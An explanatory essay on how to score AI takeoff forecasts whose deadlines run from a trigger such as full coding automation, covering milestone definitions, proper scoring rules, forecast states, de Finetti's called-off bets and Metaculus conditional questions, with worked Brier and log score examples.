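# How to Score AI Takeoff Forecasts Whose Deadlines Depend on a Trigger Not Yet Reached

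## What is a forecast with a triggered deadline, and why is it hard to grade?

A triggered forecast is a forecast of what will happen within a stated time after some event, so its deadline has no date until that event occurs. An example is "superintelligence within 12 months of full coding automation." People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often use this form because how fast AI will improve once it can do AI research is a different question from when it will be able to do that research. Such a forecast is hard to grade because it can't miss its deadline until the event, here full coding automation, has happened and someone has put a date on it.

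In this example, the trigger, or the event that starts the clock, is full coding automation. The start date is when the trigger occurred, as judged by whoever keeps the record. The outcome is superintelligence, and the window is the time allowed for it, 12 months. The delay is the time that passes between the start date and the outcome. Suppose the record keeper sets the start date at 1 March 2028 and superintelligence arrives on 1 November 2028. The delay is eight months, which is within the window, so the forecast comes true. If superintelligence had arrived in June 2029 instead, the delay would have been 15 months and the forecast would have failed.

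Most such forecasts also depend on a condition besides the trigger, usually that nobody deliberately slows AI development down, and forecasters can easily leave it unstated. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, acknowledged that it had been unclear about this. Its supplementary materials implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed the opposite. It then decided to forecast for a world where AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government halts the training of new models two months after the trigger, a grader should treat a forecast that assumed no deliberate slowdown differently from one that didn't, but can only do so if the forecaster wrote the assumption down.

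A calendar forecast, by contrast, has a fixed date as its deadline. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting contests, gives an example: "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" Whatever happens, that question will have an answer when 2030 begins. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also gives calendar dates for full coding automation, with a median of mid-2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Eli Lifland. (A median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened.) Anyone can check Kokotajlo's date in the summer of 2028. *AI 2027* also contained dated forecasts, so Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, could grade the ones for 2025 while the scenario's main events were still in the future.

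The date of superintelligence is the date of coding automation (the start) plus the delay that follows. A calendar forecast of superintelligence therefore combines two beliefs, and a forecaster can be badly wrong about the start but right about the delay. A triggered forecast covers only the delay, but it doesn't fully separate the two beliefs, because the delay may depend on the start date. In the simulations behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), an early start tends to go with a short delay. Kokotajlo doubts this and suspects that a late start could lead to an extremely short delay, because so much computing power will have accumulated by then. On either view, a figure such as "30% within 12 months" is an average over all the start dates the forecaster thinks possible, and the forecaster might well give a different figure after learning the actual date.

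### Takeoff and its milestones

Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in the example. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define it as the time between a superhuman coder and wildly superhuman capabilities. AI companies improve their AI by writing code and running experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that if AI did all the coding, coding would go about 100 times faster but progress in AI software only about five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide which to try next. Once AI makes those decisions as well, each doubling of ability may take less time than the last. But it may not, and takeoffs in the AI Futures Model range from a few months to a fizzle, in which progress has to wait for more computing power.

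Forecasters start the takeoff clock at different milestones. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from a research group that measures what AI systems can do, counts takeoff from the automation of AI research as a whole, which comes later than the automation of coding. *Takeoff Forecast* assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and gives median dates of July 2027 for a superhuman researcher and April 2028 for superintelligence. Its takeoff therefore lasts 13 months if measured from the coder, but nine if measured from the researcher. A phrase like "a one-year takeoff" is ambiguous unless it comes with the start and end milestones.

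Five milestones recur, listed here from the least to the most demanding.

In these forecasts, "full coding automation" usually means reaching an Automated Coder (AC), the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The exact test in the AI Futures Model is whether the AI, working alone on 5% of the company's computing power, gets as much coding done as the human coders would without AI.

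The older milestone, Superhuman Coder (SC), comes from *AI 2027*. It is an AI that does the best human coder's work in AI research faster and at low cost. With 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes SC as similar to AC but somewhat stronger, so a clock that starts at SC may start later.

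A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research and development, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In April 2025 the definition was stricter and also required the 30-fold speed and numbers of an SC, but the AI Futures Model dropped that requirement in December. *Takeoff Forecast* gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be an SAR, which would leave no gap between the two milestones.

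Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is AI that equals or beats the leading human experts at nearly all mental work. As a working test, it must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in today's United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Here, "much better" means that the gap between the ASI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

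All five definitions turn on what a company *would* prefer or what a system *could* do. None of them comes with an obvious date.

### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an actual result into a number. The simplest rule would award forecasters the probability they gave to what happened, so someone who said 80% would get 0.8 if the event occurred and 0.2 if it did not. This rule rewards exaggeration, as Metaculus shows with the example of a die. The chance of rolling a six is one in six, about 17%. A forecaster who honestly says 17% can expect an average of 0.72 points, since five times out of six the roll is something else and the award is 0.83. A forecaster who says 5% can expect an average of 0.80.

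A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters expect their best score from reporting what they believe. Under a strictly proper rule, any other report gives a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat scores as penalties, so that lower is better, and write the condition as

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q),

where S(P, Q) is the penalty that someone who believes Q expects from reporting P. Properness also makes scores a fair measure of knowledge. As *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) sets out, a forecaster who has extra information and makes the best use of it can expect a better score under a strictly proper rule than one who lacks it.

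Two strictly proper rules do most of the work in practice. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the result y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not: (p − y)². A little algebra shows why honesty pays. Someone who believes the chance is q and reports p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

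The forecaster can't change the second term on the right, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes 30% but reports 10% to seem cautious expects a score of 0.25, instead of the 0.21 they would expect if they reported 30%.

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score, which never exceeds 1. If the event fails to happen, a forecaster who said 99% gets a penalty of 4.6, one who said 99.9% gets 6.9, and one who said 100% gets an infinite penalty. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. Metaculus bases its scores on the log score but leaves off the minus sign, so higher scores are better there.

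Suppose forecaster A gives 30% to ASI within 12 months of AC and 60% to ASI within 36 months, which were Lifland's figures in December 2025. Forecaster B, an invented sceptic, gives 10% and 35%. If ASI comes within 12 months, A's Brier score on the shorter window is (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 and B's is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. The other scores are calculated the same way.

| Forecaster and window | Probability | Brier, if ASI comes in time | Brier, if not | Log, if ASI comes in time | Log, if not |
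|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 12 months | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| B, 12 months | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| A, 36 months | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| B, 36 months | 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 | 1.05 | 0.43 |

If ASI arrives in month 20, B scores better on the shorter window and A scores better on the longer one. A single result is also weak evidence of which forecaster understood the matter better. Even if A's 30% is exactly right, B will score better on the 12-month window seven times in ten.

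The choice of scoring rule can also change which forecaster ranks higher. On the 12-month window, A has the better expected Brier score if the true chance is above 20%, the midpoint of their two figures. On the log score, the threshold is about 18.6%. If the true chance is 19%, B is the better forecaster by the Brier score and A is better by the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that proper rules can disagree in this way about imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data. A record keeper should therefore choose the rule before any results come in.

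### Pending, running, resolved, void

Every entry in that table depends on y. A calendar forecast gets its y by the deadline at the latest, but triggered forecasts like A's and B's may never get one. AC may come next year, in 2050 or never, and both forecasters can hold their positions until then with no result to score.

A triggered forecast can be in one of four states. It is pending until its trigger is reached, and running from then until the outcome is known. It is resolved as a success on the day ASI arrives inside the window, or as a failure when the window closes without it. It is void if the record keeper withdraws it from scoring under a rule stated in advance, such as one that counts a government-ordered pause as breaking the background assumption.

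Some of a person's forecasts can resolve while others remain open. Suppose again that the start date is 1 March 2028, and that ASI has not arrived by 1 March 2029. The 12-month forecasts resolve as "no", with Brier scores of 0.09 for A and 0.01 for B, while the 36-month forecasts stay open until 1 March 2031. In March 2029, we know only that the delay exceeds 12 months. Statisticians call such a delay right-censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event happened.

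Mixing up the states produces grades that look like evidence and are not. A grader who treats pending as failed hands B a win over A before either has been tested. Treating running as failed does the same in month five, when ASI could still arrive in month nine. The opposite slip is to count successes as they come in and leave everything else open, which flatters whoever gave the highest probabilities, because during a window a success can arrive on any day and a failure only on the last. Voiding a forecast without a prior rule lets its author escape a bad result. The sums involved are not small. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public tracker, listed 11 forecasts in September 2026, of which five had settled and one had come true. It left the six open ones out and reported a success rate of 20%. Had it counted them as failures, the rate would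 have been 9%, on exactly the same facts. (Whether a pending forecast should earn some provisional score is a separate question.)

Press coverage has already failed to separate the trigger from the outcome. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" a timeline for AI doom, because AI would take longer to code autonomously. The report was right that a later trigger delays everything after it, but readers could easily mistake a change in the start date for a verdict on the takeoff forecast, which nobody could yet give. The AI Futures Model also gave a slower median takeoff than its 2025 predecessor, but this was a separate finding that came mainly from a new way of estimating how much AI research would speed itself up. No one could have inferred it from the later date for coding.

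## Which takeoff forecasts are waiting for a trigger?

Published takeoff forecasts measure their deadlines from very different events. Some count from a threshold inside an AI company, such as full coding automation. Others count from when an AI passes a public test or when economic growth reaches some rate. One of the best-known forecasts has no start date because it only predicts which of two events will come first. Whether anyone outside the AI companies will be able to grade a forecast depends largely on its trigger.

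### Thresholds inside an AI company

The takeoff forecast that Kokotajlo and Lifland published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 is a chain of three triggered forecasts, from SC to SAR, from SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and from SIAR to ASI. An SIAR is vastly better than the best human researchers at AI research, though not necessarily at anything else.

For each link, they estimated how long human researchers would need to cross the gap without AI help or more computing power. They also estimated the speedup, which is how many times faster AI software improves when the company uses AI in its research. A simulation then converts the human-only time into calendar time.

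| Gap | Human-only time, median (80% interval) | Speedup, start to end of gap | Calendar time, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The speedup grows as the work proceeds. If it climbs from a to b by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, H years of human-only work take

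H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

years. For SAR to SIAR that is 19 × (0.04 − 0.004) / 2.30, or 0.30 years, which matches the simulation.

The four years between SC and SAR are a judgment about what the first SC might lack. The 19 years between SAR and SIAR come from a rule of diminishing returns, under which equal improvements require equal percentage increases in the total research done so far. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that ten years' worth of research has been done by the time AI matches the company's median researcher, and that reaching SAR takes five more, so the total grows by a factor of 1.5. The gap from SAR to SIAR is defined as twice as large, so the total must grow by that factor twice. That brings it from 15 years to 33.75 (15 × 1.5²), an increase of about 19. If they had assumed ten years to reach SAR instead of five, the same rule would have given 60 years instead of 19.

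The evidence for the speedups is thin. To estimate the speedup from an SAR, the forecasters first multiplied together the estimated gains from each way it could help, which gave 417, but they rejected this as too high. Two other methods, based on small surveys of researchers, gave 26 and 24, and they settled on 25. Both methods include the same factor of 2.5, from a survey of eight people, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The simulation also treats each speedup as a known number, which makes its already wide intervals too narrow.

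The three median gaps add up to about nine months, but the forecast's median for the whole period from SC to ASI is 13 months. This is because each gap has a small chance of being extremely long, which can push the median of the total well above the sum of the medians. A grader therefore can't construct a forecast for the whole period by adding the median gaps. The 80% interval for ASI is also very wide, running from June 2027, three months after SC, to beyond 2100.

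The forecast's estimates depend on its assumption that SC arrives in March 2027. The ten years' worth of research is an estimate of the total at about that time, and the speedups assume the staff and computing power that the leading company would have then. The forecast also assumes that training compute stops growing once SC arrives, though no company is likely to stop adding it. If the forecast applies only when all these assumptions hold, almost certainly nobody will ever be able to score it. It can also be read more loosely, as predicting about a year from SC to ASI whenever SC arrives. This reading seems fairer, since Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves summarize the forecast as a length of time, but a record keeper has to decide whether to use it.

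Even then, the document implies two different probabilities for a 12-month window. A median of 13 months implies slightly less than 50%, but elsewhere they write that AI will "most likely" go from superhuman coders to superintelligence within a year, which implies a higher probability.

Professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave longer delays for the same chain. Four of them put the gap from SC to SAR at 0.55 years, and three put the gap from SAR to SIAR at one year, assuming SAR arrives in 2027. These are separate forecasts and could prove more accurate than the headline one.

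In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that their forecast relied heavily on intuition, and pointed readers to its successor, the AI Futures Model. The 2025 forecast no longer represents their views, but it can still be scored once its trigger is reached.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden also use a trigger inside a company, the full automation of AI research. Their 2025 paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of ordinary AI progress then fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years do. The predicted outcome is an amount of progress rather than a milestone, so a grader would need an agreed measure of an ordinary year of progress. One of the two later accepted in a comment that the paper's range for how far software can improve was much too narrow, and that a wider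 range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The published percentages may therefore understate that author's own view.

The two forecasts disagree mainly about a number called r. If total research effort doubles, the value of the AI's own research work doubles r times. When r is above 1, each improvement comes faster than the last. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median case implies an r of about 4, and they reported Davidson's latest estimate as 1.2, down from 2 in 2022. Davidson starts with how much less computing power new algorithms need to match old results, then doubles the answer to allow for entirely new abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling is too little, because old algorithms might never have reached some of those abilities, however much computing power they used. A takeoff that lasted years would be evidence against their high r, but would not by itself show that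 Davidson's estimate was right.

### Human-level AI and shares of human work

Two years before, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) had used a much earlier starting point, AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from there to AI that could readily automate all of them. The percentages weight each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.

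The method divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithm quality) it takes to train the more capable AI. Davidson guessed 10,000 times as much, but thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible. The speed is how fast effective compute grows. A toy calculation with growth of about threefold a year gave eight years. A fuller model of human investment raised that to 12, and accounting for AI speeding up research and the economy lowered it to five. When Davidson ran the model with many combinations of assumptions, the median fell to about three years.

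Davidson published personal estimates next to the model's. Both have a median of about three years, but Davidson's own range is wider:

| Chance that full automation has followed | Model: years after 20% | Davidson: years after 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 |

A table like this already contains a forecast for any window. For 12 months, the model's forecast is between 10% and 20%, and Davidson's is a little over 20%. The model's figures include only simulations that reach full automation by 2100, so they don't measure the chance that AI reaches 20% automation and then stalls permanently.

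Davidson chose the 20% starting point because 5% could come from a single success such as self-driving vehicles, while at 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. That threshold is sensible for studying the economy, but it makes a poor trigger for a forecast's deadline because it is hard to tell when AI has reached it. In 2023 Davidson used the size of the AI market to estimate that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, and conceded that the true share would be hard to measure. A listener to a podcast interview with Davidson later asked, in *Is there a public tracker depicting at what dates AI has*, whether anyone was tracking the share. Economic output can't show when AI reaches 20% either. AI at that level could add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy, but only if businesses used it wherever it was profitable, which may take years.

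Davidson also gave a best guess that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a professional. He gave no probability for this guess, so it can't be graded with the Brier score or the log score.

Researchers have been surveying experts about the same later period for longer. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers to suppose that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% and 75%. The research group AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2016 and got 10% and 50%; in 2022 it got 10% and 60%.

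The start and end of the interval both changed between the 75% and 50% estimates, so the drop doesn't show that researchers changed their minds. In the AI Impacts surveys, the interval starts only when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the outcome is machines vastly better than humans at all professions. The surveys do specify their windows, and the two-year forecast could be scored soon after the trigger. But each published figure is a group's median, so the result would grade the group and not any one respondent.

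### Public tests and polls

Metaculus has a question whose trigger was meant to be checkable by anyone. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asks how long it will take after weak artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives "before the first superintelligent AI is created." A separate Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), asks when weak AGI will arrive and defines it by a set of specific tests. These include passing a strict version of the Turing test (passing for a human in conversation), scoring well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice.

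The community's answers have moved as follows. (The dates in the right-hand column are medians for weak AGI.)

| When | Median delay to superintelligence | Middle half of the forecast | Weak AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 months | 12 to 142 | 2 October 2027 |
| October 2025 | 32.6 months | not shown | 17 October 2027 |
| October 2026 | 28.1 months | 8 to 117 | 3 September 2027 |

In two years, forecasters have barely changed their median date for the trigger but have cut the median delay by a third. Adding the two medians gives a rough date for superintelligence, which has moved from spring 2031 to the start of 2030, almost entirely because of the shorter delay. The weak AGI question was still open in October 2026, so the delay question was still pending. It could stay pending for a long time, since it is not due to resolve until 2200, and in mid-2025 Metaculus' *After a (weak)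 AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) showed a 12% chance that the delay would exceed 600 months.

An older version, Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), starts at the same milestone but ends at a superintelligent "oracle." Its median forecast in February 2025 was 19.1 months. "The Metaculus takeoff forecast" could refer to either question.

Metaculus also hosts questions about the world five years after AGI, which are measured at that point rather than over a window in which something must happen. In October 2026 the forecasts included average world economic growth of 7.4% a year, from only 35 people, and a 1% chance that humans would be extinct. For all such questions, the definition of AGI that counts as the trigger matters a great deal, since the site's median for "general" AI is November 2030, three years after its median for weak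 AGI. The median for general AI has also moved much more, from June 2033 a year earlier.

A market on Manifold, a site where users bet on questions they write themselves, uses a monthly poll instead of a definition to decide whether AGI exists. The clock starts in the first month when more people answer yes than no, and the market resolves to "no" if seven or more months pass before the same happens in a similar poll about superintelligence. When the market opened in 2024, a third of respondents thought weak AGI already existed. Nobody could dispute the start date, but the forecast measures how quickly a group of users changes its opinion, which could happen because of a new product or a good marketing campaign.

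### Doublings of world output

*Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, defines slow takeoff without using an AI milestone. By this definition, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over "a complete 4 year interval" before it first doubles within a single year. Output doubles in four years if it grows by about 19% a year.

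The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling starts. Suppose growth runs at 10%, 20%, 25% and 30% in successive years, and output then doubles in the fifth. The first four years multiply output by 2.1, so takeoff is slow. If growth instead runs at 3%, 5%, 8% and 15% before the year of doubling, those four years multiply output by only 1.3, and takeoff is fast. Without "complete," the second case would also count as slow, because any four years that include the year of doubling will show a doubling.

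AI Impacts looked for past cases of a fast takeoff in this sense, where output doubles in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found that this apparently happened between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely between 10,000 and 4000 BC, but at no other time. That favors Christiano's side, though estimates of output from so long ago are rough.

Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten. The Metaculus community was less confident of a slow takeoff. Its forecast on *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) was 57% in both April and October 2025. The question closes to forecasts in 2030 and is due to resolve in 2050.

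It isn't clear what the 57% means if neither doubling happens. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asks whether this will happen before 2050, and in October 2025 the community gave it 43%. A slow takeoff by 2050 requires such a doubling by then, so it can't be more likely than the doubling itself. Either forecasters on the older question are thinking past 2050, or they are assuming that one of the doublings happens, or the two crowds disagree. A grader would have to know which before scoring a forecast of 57%.

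*A slow takeoff might still look fast* raises a more basic objection. AI might improve gradually for years while remaining a small part of the economy, and noticeably affect world output only when it is about to account for most of it. Takeoff would then be fast by Christiano's definition even though the technology had improved gradually. This limits what we could learn from a result about how AI itself develops, but I would not call it a flaw in the forecast, which is clear about what it predicts.

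Forecasters also define "fast" and "slow" differently. As AI Impacts notes, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The 13-month takeoff in *AI 2027* is moderate on that scale but would very probably count as fast on Christiano's. Grading a forecast of "fast takeoff" therefore requires knowing which definition the forecaster meant.

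A forecast can also cover the time between a jump in economic growth and another event when nobody knows which will come first. In Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world* (2021), forecasters estimate the gap between AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% higher than in any earlier year. The middle half of the community's forecast ran from −1.5 to 15 years, so it included both possible orders. A grader who starts tracking growth only once AGI arrives could miss the start of the interval.

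### Which triggers could an outsider date?

| Forecast | Trigger | Outcome and forecast | Kind of trigger | Could an outsider date it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | SC, assumed in March 2027 | ASI; median 13 months | Threshold inside a company | Only with the company's help |
| Davidson and Houlden | Full automation of AI research | Over three years' progress in under one; about 60% | Threshold inside a company | Only with the company's help |
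| Davidson | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | 100% of tasks; median 3 years | Capability without an agreed test | Only by a rough estimate |
| Müller and Bostrom | AI can do most jobs as well as a typical person | AI far better than every human in most jobs; 10% in 2 years, 75% in 30 | Capability without an agreed test | Only by judgment |
| casens | Weak AGI | Superintelligent AI; median 28.1 months | Public capability test | Yes, if someone runs the tests |
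| Manifold | Majority in a monthly poll on AGI | Majority in a poll on superintelligence; six months or fewer | Public poll | Yes, to the month |
| Metaculus | AGI or 25% growth, whichever comes first | The other one; middle half −1.5 to 15 years | Capability or economic statistic | Growth yes, AGI less easily |
| Christiano | None | Four-year doubling before a one-year doubling; about two in three | Order of two events | Yes, once the output figures are in |

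The triggers that outsiders can date tend to matter least to the theory of takeoff. An AI could pass every test for weak AGI without speeding up AI research, and the delay that followed would be weak evidence about what happens when AI improves AI. SC and the full automation of AI research are much closer to that process, but they happen inside companies that may have commercial reasons to keep quiet. A company may not even know that it has reached SC, because the definition depends on what its AI could do if deployed in a certain way, and the company has no particular reason to find out.

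## What score does a forecast earn if its trigger has not been reached?

A forecast whose trigger has not been reached earns no score, and if the trigger never occurs, it never earns one. This rule comes from betting. Graders who break it, usually by counting the forecast as a failure, reward forecasters for giving the wrong number.

### The called-off bet

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out the logic of conditional bets in the 1920s. *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* (Baratgin, 2021) describes a typescript from September 1928 in which he imagined someone who bets that a coin will show heads if they throw it, and then doesn't throw it. That person can't claim to have won. In lectures from 1932, de Finetti used the example of two people who bet on which team will win a football match and agree that a draw voids the bet.

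In formal logic, by contrast, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so leaving the coin in your pocket makes the statement true. De Finetti saw that a bet on "if A, then B" needs a third result. The bettor wins if A and B both happen and loses if A happens without B. If A doesn't happen, the bet is off and everyone gets their money back.

De Finetti later used such bets to define P(B given A), the probability of B if A happens. The fair price of a called-off bet, as a share of what it pays, is P(A and B) divided by P(A), and an opponent can take money from anyone who uses a different price. Suppose someone gives AC a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date, and a 15% chance of both arriving by then and leading to ASI within 12 months. They should pay $30 for a called-off bet that returns $100 if ASI follows AC in time. If they are willing to pay $40, the opponent can sell them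 that bet, buy a bet from them for $15 that pays $100 if both things happen, and sell them a bet for $20 that pays $40 if AC arrives by the date. They then lose $5 whatever happens.

Scores can follow the same pattern, as in de Finetti's 1974 version, which multiplies the squared error by 1 if the condition occurs and by 0 if it doesn't (described in Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's 2013 paper, *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations*). De Finetti proved that a set of forecasts protects a bettor from a guaranteed loss exactly when no rival set is certain to beat it on this score. Schervish and colleagues extend the proof to a broad family of strictly proper scoring rules, so it doesn't depend on the Brier score.

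The record keeper should not average in a zero for a forecast whose trigger has not been reached, because zero is the Brier score of a perfect forecast. Suppose a forecaster has one scored forecast, with a Brier score of 0.49, and nine whose triggers never occurred. Averaging in nine zeros gives 0.049, which looks superb. The correct average is 0.49, from one forecast.

### How Metaculus applies the rule

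In February 2023 Metaculus introduced "conditional pairs", which join two yes-or-no questions called the parent and the child. Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves "yes" and another if it resolves "no". In one early pair, the child was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025, and the parent was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would have 5% of the market by March 2024. The community gave Alphabet's fall a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it didn't.

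Metaculus scores only the branch that matches how the parent question resolved. If Bing fell short and Alphabet's value then dropped, Metaculus would score the 44% forecast like a forecast on any ordinary question that resolved "yes", and it would not score the 56% forecast.

Since April 2023 Metaculus has called this "annulling" a question, and has reserved "ambiguous" for questions where nobody can tell what happened. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question failed. Neither gets a score, but the distinction is worth copying for triggers inside AI companies, to separate a company that certainly never reached SC from one that may have reached it without telling anyone.

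Conditional pairs don't quite fit most takeoff forecasts, because a parent can resolve "no" only if it has a deadline. "AC arrives", for example, can't resolve "no" unless it is changed to something like "AC arrives before 2030". A triggered forecast with no such deadline stays pending indefinitely, unless the record gives it an expiry date. Metaculus later allowed the child to be a number or a date, though the parent must still be a yes-or-no question. Forecasters could therefore give a full range of delays to ASI on the condition that AC arrives before 2030. That forecast would differ slightly from the original. If an earlier AC tends to mean a shorter delay, ASI is more likely to follow within 12 months when AC arrives before 2030 than when AC arrives at any time.

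### Why honesty pays under this rule

Let A now stand for the trigger and B for the outcome within its window (events, not the two forecasters compared earlier). The forecaster believes that P(B given A) is q and reports p. If A doesn't occur, the penalty is zero. If it does, the penalty is S(p, 1) when B follows and S(p, 0) when it doesn't. The expected penalty is therefore

P(A) × [q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)].

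The part in square brackets is the expected penalty on an ordinary forecast for someone who believes q and reports p. Under a proper rule, it is lowest when p equals q. Multiplying it by P(A) scales every report's expected penalty by the same factor, so the best report doesn't change. The called-off rule is therefore proper whenever the underlying score is.

Suppose the trigger has a 50% chance of being reached, so P(A) = 0.5, and the forecaster believes the outcome has a 30% chance of following in time if it is, so q = 0.3. These are close to Lifland's figures for AC by mid-2030 and ASI within 12 months of AC, if the 30% also holds when AC arrives by mid-2030. If there is no penalty when the trigger isn't reached, reporting a probability p has an expected Brier penalty of 0.5 × [(p − 0.3)² + 0.21]. Reporting the honest 30% gives 0.105, and reporting 15% gives 0.116.

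If P(A), the probability that the trigger is reached, is zero, every report has the same expected penalty, so the scoring rule no longer favours the honest one. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves the general result that a strictly proper score, applied only to the condition that occurs, gives forecasters a strict incentive to be honest only about conditions that can occur.

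### What happens if an unreached trigger counts as a failure

Suppose a grader marks "ASI within 12 months of AC" as false if mid-2030 passes without AC. The forecast then gets a "yes" only if A and B both occur, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The expected Brier penalty becomes (p − 0.15)² + 0.1275, so a forecaster whose true estimate is 30% gets the best expected score by reporting 15%.

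A grader could also follow formal logic and count the forecast as true if the trigger is not reached. The best probability to report is then 65%, which is the 50% chance that the trigger is not reached plus the 15% chance that the trigger and the forecast outcome both happen. The table gives the expected Brier penalty for four reported probabilities under each rule.

| Report | No score without the trigger | Counted as "no" without the trigger | Counted as "yes" without the trigger |
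|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.125 | 0.130 | 0.530 |
| 15% | 0.116 | **0.128** | 0.478 |
| 30% | **0.105** | 0.150 | 0.350 |
| 65% | 0.166 | 0.378 | **0.228** |

Hardly anyone would openly adopt the last column, though a forecaster who boasts that a takeoff forecast has never been wrong is relying on something like it. The middle column is more tempting, but it gives a sceptic who says 10% a better expected score than a forecaster who says 30%, even though 30% is exactly right. This distortion grows as the trigger becomes less likely. If AC had a 10% chance of arriving by the deadline, a forecaster would get the best expected score by saying 3%.

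The rule also makes forecasts less informative for readers. If forecasters adapt to it, a published 15% could mean a slow takeoff, a late start or some mix of the two, which a triggered forecast was meant to separate. A question can reasonably ask for the chance that AC arrives by mid-2030 *and* ASI follows within 12 months, and 15% is the honest answer to that question, but it has to be written that way from the start.

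### Scoring the trigger as well

A record keeper who doesn't want to wait can ask for two probabilities, one for the trigger by some date and one for the outcome if the trigger occurs. Multiplying them gives the probability of both. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the log score splits into two parts:

−ln P(A and B) = −ln P(A) − ln P(B given A).

If a forecast gives a 50% chance that AC arrives by the date and a 30% chance that ASI then follows in time, the trigger part scores 0.69 whether or not AC arrives by the date. If it doesn't, scoring ends there. If it does, the 0.69 is fixed from then on, and the second part later adds 1.20 if ASI follows in time or 0.36 if it doesn't.

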